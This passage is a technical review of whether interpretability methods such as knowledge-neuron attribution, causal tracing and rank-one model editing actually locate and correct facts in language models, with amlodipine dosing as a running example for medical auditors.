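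A similar but less severe problem affects the school subjects. Neurons that matter for a biology question but not for a geography question may matter for biology questions in general.

The test also reuses the questions that were used to find the neurons. An attribution score already estimates how far the correct letter's probability would fall if a neuron were set to zero, so the probability is almost guaranteed to fall somewhat. New wordings of the same questions would have been a harder test.

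### How often the answer changed

A fall of 27.7 per cent would lower the probability of a correct letter from 0.80 to 0.58, and the model would still choose it. Chen and colleagues counted how often their changes flipped the model's choice, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On school subjects, doubling the neurons' activations flipped 12.6 per cent of the answers and zeroing them flipped 18.2 per cent. On the language questions, the figures were 16.6 and 24.8 per cent. Changing random neurons never flipped more than 0.3 per cent, so the effect is real. But more than four in five answers on school subjects stayed the same when the neurons were zeroed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those neurons hold the fact on their own.

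Zeroing the neurons found by knowledge attribution alone cut the correct letter's probability by 86 per cent but changed only 3.8 per cent of the answers on school subjects. If a letter loses most of its probability and still ranks first, the other letters must have lost probability too. Most of these neurons probably promote option letters in general, or make the model more likely to reply with a letter at all.

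### Predicting answers from the neurons

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the right answers from the neurons. They pooled the neurons found for a subject, took new questions in that subject, and calculated the gradient of each answer letter's probability with respect to the pooled neurons. They predicted the letter with the highest total gradient.

| Accuracy | Biology | Chemistry | Geography |
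|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pooled neurons | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| The whole model, asked normally | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

They suggest that the neurons' activity reflects the model's reasoning to some extent and might be used, for example, for fact-checking. The evidence is weak because each subject had only about 20 questions, so the gap in chemistry amounts to roughly one question.

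Guessing is also the wrong baseline. Letter probabilities come from a softmax, so the gradient for letter $i$ with respect to a neuron $n$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial n} = p_i\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial n} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial n}\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the letter's logit. If the whole model gives a letter a probability near zero, its gradient is near zero too, whichever neurons the researcher picked. The whole model's opinion therefore leaks into the prediction, and a random set of neurons might well beat 25 per cent. Chen and colleagues compare the pooled neurons with guessing and with the whole model, but not with random neurons.

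The questions were also unusually easy. For this test, the researchers replaced all the wrong options with answers from other subjects, so a model could often find the biology answer by noticing which option was about biology. That probably helped a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 score 96 per cent.

### How a model picks a letter

To reply "B", a model has to work out the answer and then find the letter beside it. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) traced this step in three general models by patching between two versions of a question that differ only in the position of the correct option. Both versions test the same fact, so any effect comes from the choice of letter.

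In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, copying the output of layer 24 at the last token was enough to change the letter the model chose. A single attention head in that layer accounted for the effect. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 then widened the gap between the chosen letter and the rest, while the feed-forward blocks raised all the letters about equally. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B followed a similar sequence in different layers.

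QRNCA searches only the feed-forward blocks. If Llama-2-7B works like Olmo, the neurons there that promote answer letters mostly promote all of them, which would explain why the 86 per cent fall changed almost no answers. Such neurons score highly on every question and contain no biology or pharmacology, so they should be excluded. Excluding QRNCA's common neurons, which include ones for "B" and "C", cut the effect of zeroing on a question's own answer by more than half, from 59.3 to 27.7 per cent, but cut the effect on unrelated questions by far more. The remaining neurons may supply content that the attention heads use to select an answer.

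In Yu and Ananiadou's terms, a neuron that writes "5" into the output is a value neuron for that number. It has no direct part in producing the output "B", even when B is the option for a dose of 5. A search based on answer letters could therefore miss the neurons that put the 5 into a written answer.

Neurons found with the answer labels A, B, C and D also might not all reappear with unusual labels. When Wiegreffe and colleagues used Q, Z, R and X instead, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the new letters only at layer 29.

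They also built a control task that needs no knowledge. They told each model that corn is yellow, asked what colour corn is, and offered four lettered colours. Every model they tested could write "yellow", but some could not reliably choose its letter. One Olmo model went from near chance to nearly perfect on this task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. A small medical model might likewise be able to write the correct dose of amlodipine and still fail a lettered question about it.

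### What the wrong options leave to be known

One of Chen and colleagues' English questions is where Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, was born, with Montevideo, Bengaluru, Parsons and Moscow as the options. A model that had learned nothing about him could still pick Moscow because his name sounds Russian. The neurons behind that choice might represent only that the name is Russian.

The same shortcut works for questions about doses. Suppose an auditor asks for the usual adult starting dose of amlodipine, with 5, 50 and 500 mg as the options in one version and 2.5, 5 and 10 mg in another. Three hypothetical neurons would behave as follows.

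| What the neuron promotes | Options of 5, 50 and 500 mg | Options of 2.5, 5 and 10 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Small doses for blood-pressure tablets | The right answer | 2.5 mg, which is wrong |
| Any strength in which amlodipine is sold | The right answer | All three equally |
| The usual starting dose of amlodipine | The right answer | The right answer |

When the doses offered as options differ tenfold, all three neurons raise the probability of the correct letter, so a method that scores this probability cannot tell them apart. Only the last neuron raises it when the doses are close. With close doses, the question also has to specify the patient, because 2.5 mg is a legitimate starting dose for some people.

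Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured a shortcut of this kind for real drugs, which is to infer a drug's class from the ending of its name. They asked models what a drug is and offered the definition of its class, two definitions from unrelated drugs, and the option that no such drug exists. They then replaced the start of the name, the ending, or both with invented syllables. Leaving out the averaging over ten invented versions, the score for the ending is

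$$\text{AffixScore} = \frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{invented}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{invented}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of the right definition. If $p$ is 0.90 for the real name, 0.80 for an invented name with the real ending, and 0.30 for a wholly invented name, the score is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. Five sixths of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug would then come from the ending.

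Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer depended mainly on the ending of the drug's name for 206 of 653 drugs, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's did for 120. Qwen's multiple-choice score was almost the same whether its answer depended on the ending or the whole name, as it chose the right definition 92.8 per cent of the time for the first group and 93.2 per cent for the second. When the researchers instead asked whether a drug works for a given condition, and measured how readily the model said yes, the number of drugs for which the answer depended on the ending fell to 110 in Qwen and 80 in OLMo.

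Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by the institute that develops Olmo, adds that the model relied more on name endings for rarer drugs. The correlation in the study itself was weak (−0.21) and appeared only in the multiple-choice task.

Mo and colleagues also patched activations in OLMo and Qwen. For drugs where the answer depended on the name's ending, activations from an invented name with the same ending restored about as much of the answer as activations from the real name. The effects were strongest at the end of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. An auditor who patched "amlodipine" in a question with easy options could therefore see a clear peak in the earlier layers that shows only where the model handles "-dipine".

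### Medical questions without their options

If a model used the same knowledge in the same way to choose a letter and to write an answer, its accuracy should be similar in both. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested this on 2,576 questions from two medical exam sets and a bank of practice cases. Twelve current models answered each question with its options and again without them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the written answers matched the official ones. A human expert checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49.

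Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent, and every model lost at least 24 percentage points. The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, lost the most (40.0 and 37.6 points), although MedGemma 4B's loss was close to the average on the practice cases alone.

Lucky guesses explain only a little of this. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest, then

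$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.823$$

which gives $k = 0.764$. Without options the model should then score about 76 per cent, and the average was 25 points lower. Partial knowledge probably explains more, since a model that can rule out two options has an even chance with the others. Some questions may also have been unfair without their options, for instance those that ask which of several statements is false, and a written answer can be reasonable without matching the official one. The true gap in knowledge is likely to be smaller than 31 points.

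The gap also appears outside medicine. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that multiple choice overstated accuracy on questions about the news by 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Most neuron studies use small open models, where the gap between the two formats may be largest.

These studies show that a model often picks a medical answer it would not have written, though none of them looked at neurons. For those questions, the neurons that make the correct letter more likely cannot be the ones that produce a correct written answer, because the model doesn't write one.

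### Changing one option or one name

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 68 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option, which a model could recognise, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer. The models reasoned in writing before they chose.

Accuracy fell from 92.6 to 83.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 95.6 to 79.4 per cent for o3-mini, both of which were trained to reason at length. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models for which Marinescu and colleagues drew a knowledge map, fell from 80.9 to 42.6 per cent. Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns. That is plausible, but the altered question is also harder, because the model has to reject three options with confidence. Models may also avoid "none" options for reasons unrelated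 to medicine. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), accuracy likewise dropped substantially for almost every model when no listed answer was correct.

A drug is the same medicine under its generic and brand names. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions that the swap had made ambiguous. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6 to 69.7 per cent, with most of the drop on MedMCQA, where it fell from 78.2 to 66.7 per cent. These are older models, and current ones may do better.

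When asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to generic ones more than 97 per cent of the time, but they did not always use this link. An auditor who uses questions about "amlodipine" to find a set of neurons therefore cannot be sure that the model uses the same neurons for "Norvasc", even if it can state that the two are the same drug.

The results of Gallifant and colleagues also raise doubts about using Llama-2-7B for medicine. Its base version scored 37.3 per cent on the original MedQA questions and 34.2 per cent on the original MedMCQA questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The instruction-tuned version that Chen and colleagues used may do somewhat better. Still, if a model mostly guesses, neurons that raise the probability of the correct letter don't represent knowledge of the answer.

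### Making the test harder to pass by accident

An auditor who wants to keep using letter answers can rule out many of these explanations by placing the correct dose once in each of the four positions, then repeating the whole set with unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X. This requires eight prompts per question instead of QRNCA's three, so 1,000 drug questions would take about 89 hours on the same hardware instead of 33, which is slow but feasible.

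A version of the corn question would identify neurons that only handle letters. The prompt would state that the usual starting dose of amlodipine is 5 mg and then ask for the dose, giving the same options. Neurons that matter as much here as in the ordinary question help the model copy an answer and find its letter, so the auditor can discard them. Showing the options without the question would also help. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study could reconstruct about a quarter of exam questions from the options alone, so the options may activate relevant neurons by themselves.

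The wrong options should be doses that a poorly informed prescriber might choose. *LABEL* (2026), a study of what models know about drugs and diseases, includes a version of its test with harder wrong options for a similar purpose. For amlodipine, adding 30 mg to the close options would also detect a model that relies on the "-dipine" ending, because 30 mg is a common starting dose of extended-release nifedipine.

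The probability change ratio needs stricter comparisons too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that zeroing the amlodipine neurons lowers the right letter's probability by 28 per cent on the amlodipine question, 25 per cent on the same question about lisinopril, and 5 per cent on a geography question. The ratio is 5.6 against the geography question, as good as QRNCA's published result, but only 1.1 against the lisinopril question, so the neurons are barely specific to amlodipine. The auditor should run the same comparison with a question about amlodipine's maximum dose.

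Finally, the auditor should set the neurons to zero and ask for the dose in free text, under both "amlodipine" and "Norvasc", then repeat this with random sets of neurons of the same size. The test should also include an invented drug ending in "-dipine", because some of the medical models that Mo and colleagues tested treated even meaningless names as real medicines. If the chosen letter changes but the model still writes "5 mg once daily", the neurons affect how it answers multiple-choice questions but not what it tells patients.

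## Does a located site hold the fact, and does editing it correct the model?

A set of neurons could pass all of these checks for one question about amlodipine and still not hold the dose. If it did, a search should find roughly the same neurons whatever the question's wording. Changing those neurons should also change every answer that depends on the dose, including answers to questions the engineer never tried. Researchers have tested both expectations, mostly on general facts and small models, and neither is well supported.

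### Neurons for "these" and "those"

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. They used pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for neurons that raise the probability of the right word. They found the same layer 9 neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the same layer 10 neuron for 93 per cent of the nouns paired with "this" and 75 per cent of the nouns paired with "that".

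Grammar looked about as localised as capitals and birthplaces on the measures Dai and colleagues had used for facts, and its neurons were in the same top layers. A method that measures influence on a word should find grammar neurons as well as fact neurons, so this result is by itself only a weak objection.

Silencing the plural neuron gave a result that is harder to reconcile with the theory. It lowered the probabilities of "these", "several" and "both", as expected, but also lowered that of "scattered". That word is not plural ("scattered rioting" is correct English), though it usually comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. A neuron found with a question about amlodipine might likewise reflect only that "5 mg" often appears near the drug's name.

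Silencing the neurons also rarely changed BERT's choice. In the most affected set of sentences, BERT's preference for the grammatical word fell from 100 to 94.8 per cent. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

They conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, meaning that the blocks make certain words more likely after certain other words without representing the fact that the words express. The experiments don't quite establish this, because the method selects only two to five neurons, and a fact that depended on fifty feed-forward neurons would also survive the loss of those few.

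### Different wordings, different neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether the neurons stay the same when the wording changes. (This is a different team from the one behind QRNCA.) They took general facts with several wordings each and ran the search separately for every wording, in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then gave each fact a consistency score:

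$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for at least one wording}}$$

If four wordings produce 20 different neurons in total, and 3 of them appear for more than one wording, the score is 0.15. The measure is lenient because a neuron has to appear for only two of the wordings to count.

The researchers called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a fixed threshold. All three attribution methods classified 42 per cent of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 77 per cent in Llama-3-8B, so the newest model did worst. Even the facts classified as consistent in Llama-3-8B averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, so more than four in five of the neurons appeared for only one wording.

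An attribution method that picked neurons partly at random would produce the same pattern, returning a different set for each wording even when the fact stayed in one place. The agreement between the three methods is some evidence against this, but at least two of them rely on integrated gradients and could share the same faults. The team also reports a highly significant difference in scores between consistent and inconsistent facts, but this is not further evidence because they had used the same score to sort the facts into those groups.

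Their editing experiment is better evidence. They set the weights of the located neurons to zero and checked whether the model lost the fact. The results for Llama-3-8B are below. Success scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Success on the same wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated facts kept | Rise in perplexity |
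|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | Those for every wording | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | Those for every wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons behind one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. Erasing the neurons behind all of them worked better but doubled the model's perplexity and damaged many unrelated facts. Erasure had only modest success in every case, scoring about a third even on the wording used to find the neurons.

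Chen, Cao and colleagues propose a revised form of localisation, "query localisation", in which neurons are tied to a particular wording of a question and attention selects which ones to use. An editing method that accounts for how consistently a neuron appears beat two baselines by 8 and 9 per cent at erasing facts from Llama-3-8B, which gives the idea some support.

If query localisation is correct, much of the reason for looking inside a medical model disappears. Auditors hoped that inspecting one site would show how the model responds to wordings nobody had tested. But the neurons behind "What is the maximum dose of amlodipine?" may reveal little about "How much Norvasc can I take in a day?", and finding the neurons for the second question takes far longer than asking it.

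### Backup neurons

Silencing neurons one at a time can also miss the ones that matter. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, describes pairs of "degenerate neurons". The model still gives the right answer after silencing either neuron in a pair, but not after silencing both.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives the correct dose a probability of 0.80. Silencing neuron A lowers this to 0.78, silencing neuron B to 0.77, and silencing both to 0.25. An auditor who tested only single neurons would conclude that neither was much involved in recalling the dose. The researchers took the term from biology, and they avoid calling the neurons redundant because each may also help with other facts, so deleting one could damage those.

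Finding every such group is impractical because even 20 neurons have more than a million subsets. The researchers tested only pairs (190 for 20 neurons), and only among neurons that attribution had already picked out. These tests would miss a backup that attribution overlooked, or a group of three in which any one neuron is enough.

The same study also has a result that favours localisation. Chen, Cao and colleagues asked a model for the same fact in several languages and kept the neurons that appeared in every language. They report that editing these neurons changed the fact across languages more successfully than existing methods. A single edit might therefore correct a dose in both English and Spanish. However, they tested how specific the neurons were by comparing each fact with one of a different type, so neurons that deal with capital cities in general would pass as neurons for the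 capital of Tanzania.

### Searching for a planted text

When a model learns a fact in ordinary training, no one knows the correct location against which to check a search method's answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by training text into locations they had chosen. Their INJ benchmark uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly picked a small share of the value vectors in the feed-forward blocks and trained only those until the model had nearly memorised the sentence. They then counted how many of the corresponding neurons each search method found.

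Their DEL benchmark uses text that the models had memorised in ordinary training. The model is given the first 32 tokens of a passage and must reproduce the next 48. The researchers silenced the neurons that a method identified and measured how much worse the model recited that passage and others. The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B, an open model. In INJ, 0.1 per cent of neurons were planted and the same share guessed, while in DEL 0.5 per cent were silenced.

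| Search method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 48.5% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Size of activation | 34.0% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

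Hard Concrete and Slimming both learn a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while still letting the model recite the passage. They probably do better because they select neurons jointly, whereas integrated gradients, the basis of knowledge attribution and QRNCA, scores each one separately.

This is the best evidence I know of against the claim that localisation finds nothing. Every method found the planted neurons at hundreds of times the chance rate and harmed the target passage more than other passages. But the methods were imprecise. Integrated gradients missed about 70 per cent of the planted neurons, and 0.5 per cent of the neurons in a model of this size is roughly 2,500, far more than the dozen or so QRNCA returns.

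The other passages damaged tended to be similar to the target. In GPT2-XL, silencing the neurons for one mailing address harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another in a similar way. Chang and colleagues suggest that the search methods may be at fault, or that the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could isolate one of them. Doses resemble one another at least as much as addresses do, so the second possibility would make it difficult to edit one drug alone.

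The memorised text was also spread over many layers. Silencing a fixed number of neurons across 47 layers of GPT2-XL erased more of a passage than silencing the same number in any single layer except the bottom one tested. Silencing neurons in that layer also badly damaged the model's recall of the other passages.

These benchmarks test recitation, which Chang and colleagues distinguish from knowing a fact that can be put in many ways. The planting may also make the search too easy, because training a few weights on a single sentence, with the rest of the model frozen, could leave a much clearer trace than a dose that the model learned gradually from thousands of documents.

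### Planted facts in newer models

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts more realistically and in newer models, the OLMo versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They mixed texts about 1,200 fictional people with billions of tokens of ordinary text. The people came from PANORAMA, an existing collection of profiles with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5 per cent of the eligible weights, scattered at random through the model. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight.

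They then used several methods to make the model forget the people in three of the groups, and measured whether each method had changed the right weights. An AUC of 0.5 means that a method was no better than chance at changing the planted weights rather than others.

On email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit (which descends from the editing method ROME) and MemFlex (which uses gradients to choose parts of the model) both scored about 0.5. SimNPO, which does not try to locate anything, scored 0.515. A simple method scored 0.915, but it was given the locations of the facts, which made a high score almost certain.

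This test puts AlphaEdit and MemFlex at a serious disadvantage. They select whole matrices or modules, and the planted weights were scattered through nearly all of them, so there was no right module to choose. Scoring the two methods only within the modules they edited did not help them. Boglioni and colleagues also followed earlier advice to edit the early and middle layers with AlphaEdit, instead of running causal tracing. The experiment therefore shows that these methods cannot find facts scattered in this way. It does not show whether models store ordinary facts like this, and the researchers accept that storage may not always be very localised.

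The researchers then briefly trained each model on other people's details and asked up to 200 times for each email address it was supposed to have forgotten. The models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex revealed many of them. The model treated with SimNPO revealed fewer, and the model edited in the right place revealed the fewest. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO did as well as editing in the right place. Similarly, an engineer who replaced an old dose with a new one could see the right answer in every test while the old dose remained in the weights.

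### Causal tracing and the rank-one edit

Much of the hope that locating a fact would help to correct it comes from work by Meng, Bau and colleagues in 2022. They introduced causal tracing, an early form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. For "The capital of Canada is", the researcher adds noise to the vectors for "Canada", then restores individual activations and records how much of the probability of "Ottawa" each one recovers. They found that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject, and concluded that these blocks recall the fact and that attention in later layers copies it to the answer.

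Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second matrix of one such block. Let $a$ be the list of neuron activations at the last token of "amlodipine", $W$ the matrix, and $u$ an output that would lead the later layers to give the new answer. Leaving out a correction that ROME adds to protect other facts, the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(u - Wa)\,a^\top}{a^\top a}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $a$ gives exactly $u$, so the block now produces the desired output for amlodipine. For another drug with activations $b$, the output changes by

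$$W'b - Wb = (u - Wa)\,\frac{a^\top b}{a^\top a}$$

If the fraction for felodipine, a related drug, is 0.3, felodipine receives 30 per cent of the change meant for amlodipine. ROME's correction reduces this spillover, but some may remain.

This arithmetic does not require the old answer to have been in $W$. The edit can work in any layer where the activations identify the drug and the later layers respond to the new output. This probably explains why Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that a layer's causal tracing score was a poor guide to how well an edit there would work. Chang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that editing success and localisation are uncorrelated. According to Boglioni and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about methods that make a model forget.

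Niu and colleagues agree that the traces are unreliable. When they traced grammar and many facts, they did not find the supposed division between middle feed-forward blocks and late attention. But they disagree with the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help people change its behaviour. They think the problem is that ROME edits only feed-forward weights, and that an edit based on the whole pathway, including attention, might succeed. They concede that the methods for mapping such pathways are ad hoc and have covered only a few tasks.

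In tests by Niu and colleagues, ROME changed the answer to the edited question for 96 to 100 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2, but the change did not always carry over to other wordings. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, the model still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

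An earlier evaluation that they cite found that editing methods succeeded on about 90 per cent of simple rewordings but only about 50 per cent of implied facts. For example, if an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin.

### Updating models on cancer treatment

Medicine has its own editing methods and tests. One method, MedLaSA, uses causal tracing to set how strongly it changes each layer. The most demanding test is the benchmark in *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, September 2026). According to that paper, the earlier benchmarks MedCF and MedFE test rewordings of an edited fact, and MedEditBench tests reasoning with it, but none of them tests reversed comparisons or open treatment advice.

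MedKIT contains 6,196 comparisons of cancer treatments from published trials. In one, the drug combination FULV was inferior to another, IFL, for colon cancer after surgery. The researchers tested 12 updating methods on five models with about 4 or 8 billion parameters, two of them medical. They updated the models in 48 weekly batches, using 283 comparisons from 2025 onwards that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

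The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, for the two most successful approaches. MEMOIR stores edits in an added memory. Continual post-training trains the model further on the new facts. Its figures are averages of three variants.

| What the model had to do | MEMOIR | Continual post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question used for the update | +60 | +49 |
| Answer it in other words | +51 | +36 |
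| Answer with the two treatments swapped | +14 | +19 |
| Compare the treatments in its own words | −1 | About 0 |
| Recommend a treatment consistent with the new fact | −2 | About 0 |

The gains on swapped treatments may be smaller than they look. In 43 per cent of the benchmark's comparisons the treatments do not differ, so swapping them leaves the answer unchanged. A model that had only memorised "no difference" would get those questions right.

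Two other methods, GRACE and IKE, gained 46 and 51 points on the original question but almost none when it was reworded. The medical models did no better than the general ones. GPT-4o marked the written answers. Its marks correlated more strongly with those of two clinicians on comparisons (0.83) than on recommendations (0.64), so the last row of the table is the least certain.

Of the methods in this study, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are closest to the idea of finding a fact and correcting it where it is stored. Both descend from ROME and edit selected feed-forward layers. MEMIT gained only 21 points on the original question, and AlphaEdit lost 9. Scores on written comparisons fell by as much as 59 points, and both methods substantially damaged neighbouring cancer facts and the models' general abilities.

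Some of this harm probably comes from making so many edits in a row, and a single edit to one drug might do far less. MEMIT also did better on a set of changing general facts from Wikidata. It gained 38.1 points on the original question and 22.8 on rewordings, and lost only 1.9 on neighbouring facts, but it gained nothing on questions that required reasoning with the new fact.

It is hard to tell from these results whether locating the medical facts helped. Continual post-training beat the methods that edit selected layers, but the approaches differ in many ways besides location. A fair test would keep the method fixed and change only the location. With MedLaSA, for example, one could shuffle the strengths that causal tracing assigns to the layers and see whether the edits get worse.

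The models could use the new facts when the prompt included the right evidence, which raised scores by 20 to 50 points on every kind of task. For a changed dose, supplying the current label with each question may therefore be a better correction than any edit to the weights. This depends on finding the right document. A simple keyword search placed it in the top three results only about 40 per cent of the time here, though a drug's label should be easier to find than one trial among thousands.

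Edits can also lose their effect. MEMOIR gained 48 points when the researchers tested new updates immediately, but it lost 32 of those points as later updates were applied.

### Checking an edit to amlodipine's maximum dose

Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum adult dose of amlodipine from 10 mg to 7.5 mg a day, and an engineer edits a model to match. The first check is to ask the model about the new limit in many wordings, which should include "What is the most amlodipine an adult can take in a day?", "What is the upper limit for Norvasc?" and "My doctor wants to raise my amlodipine. How high can it go?" The answer to each should be 7.5 mg a day.

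The next checks cover what follows from the new maximum and what should stay as it was.

| Kind of check | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | Can an adult take two 5 mg tablets of amlodipine a day? | No |
| Implied | Is a combination tablet with 10 mg of amlodipine within the limit? | No |
| Comparison | Which has the higher maximum, amlodipine or felodipine? | Felodipine |
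| Same drug, unchanged | What is the usual adult starting dose of amlodipine? | 5 mg once a day |
| Same drug, unchanged | What is the simvastatin limit for someone on amlodipine? | 20 mg a day |
| Neighbouring drug | What is the maximum dose of felodipine? | 10 mg a day |
| Neighbouring drug | What is the usual starting dose of lisinopril? | 10 mg a day |

Felodipine is a good neighbour to test because it belongs to the same class, has the same name ending and had the same maximum before the change. If the edit affects related drugs, the model may also give felodipine's maximum as 7.5 mg. Testing lisinopril would show whether the edit has caused a cruder error, making "10 mg" less likely for blood-pressure tablets in general.

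The engineer should also ask all of these questions before the edit, because a wrong answer about felodipine's maximum afterwards isn't a sign of damage if the model never knew it. The question about two tablets also requires arithmetic, so the engineer should ask the unedited model whether an adult can take three 5 mg tablets, which exceeds the old limit. If the model gets this wrong, a later wrong answer about two tablets may have nothing to do with the edit. If the edited model answers the two-tablet question correctly only when the prompt states the new maximum, it can do the arithmetic, but the edit has failed to supply the number.

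Testing the edited question and the five others that mention amlodipine takes 120 prompts, with ten wordings of each question and both names for the drug. The two questions about neighbouring drugs take another 20. The engineer would have to repeat all 140 after each later edit, since new edits can undo old ones.

None of this would show that the edit changed the place where the model stored the old maximum dose. To test that, the engineer could make the same edit in fresh copies of the model, targeting a layer with a low tracing score and several randomly chosen layers, and run the same prompts on each copy. If those edits work equally well, the success of the original edit is no evidence that the dose was stored at the original site.

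## Do the methods work on long or hedged answers?

The checks on an edited maximum dose rely on the model replying with a number, but chat assistants often reply with a paragraph. If asked for the usual starting dose of amlodipine, one model might write "5 mg once daily" and another "Typically 2.5 to 5 mg, depending on age and liver function". Both answers fit the label, but knowledge attribution and activation patching could give very different results for them because these methods usually score one token at one position.

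### What a hedge does to the score

In this invented example, a model answers the question twice, once when told to be brief and once in its ordinary chat style. The table shows the probabilities for the first token of each reply.

| First token | Told to be brief | Ordinary chat style |
|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| "10" | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| "Typically" | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Anything else | 0.11 | 0.428 |

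The probability of "5" is 40 times lower in the chat run than in the brief run, although the model's weights are the same. Suppose that removing a certain neuron halves this probability in both runs. The neuron's attribution score is 0.40 in the brief run but 0.01 in the chat run, so a search based on the chat run would probably miss it. The researcher could instead attribute the model's most likely next token, but in the chat run that token is "Typically". The top neurons would then be those that help produce a cautious opening, and they would also rank highly for questions unrelated to medicine, such as one about house prices.

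The logit difference between "5" and "10" is more reliable here, because "5" is ten times as probable as "10" in both columns, which gives a difference of ln 10, or 2.3. That ratio isn't guaranteed to stay constant in real models, because a model that is about to write "Typically" doesn't need the dose yet and may not retrieve it until a token or two later.

Researchers have mostly avoided testing the methods on long or hedged answers. Chen and colleagues present QRNCA as a method for long-form texts, but it attributes only the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) studies only single-word predictions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) defends scoring only the first token of an answer, partly because earlier work found that models predict the first token of a name about as accurately as the whole name. Scoring the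 first token is reasonable for a name such as "Ottawa" but not for a dose such as 2.5 mg, whose first token may be only "2".

### Scoring an answer that the researcher supplies

One repair is to fix the whole answer in advance and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $a_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The researcher feeds the model those earlier tokens even if it would have written different ones, which is called teacher forcing.

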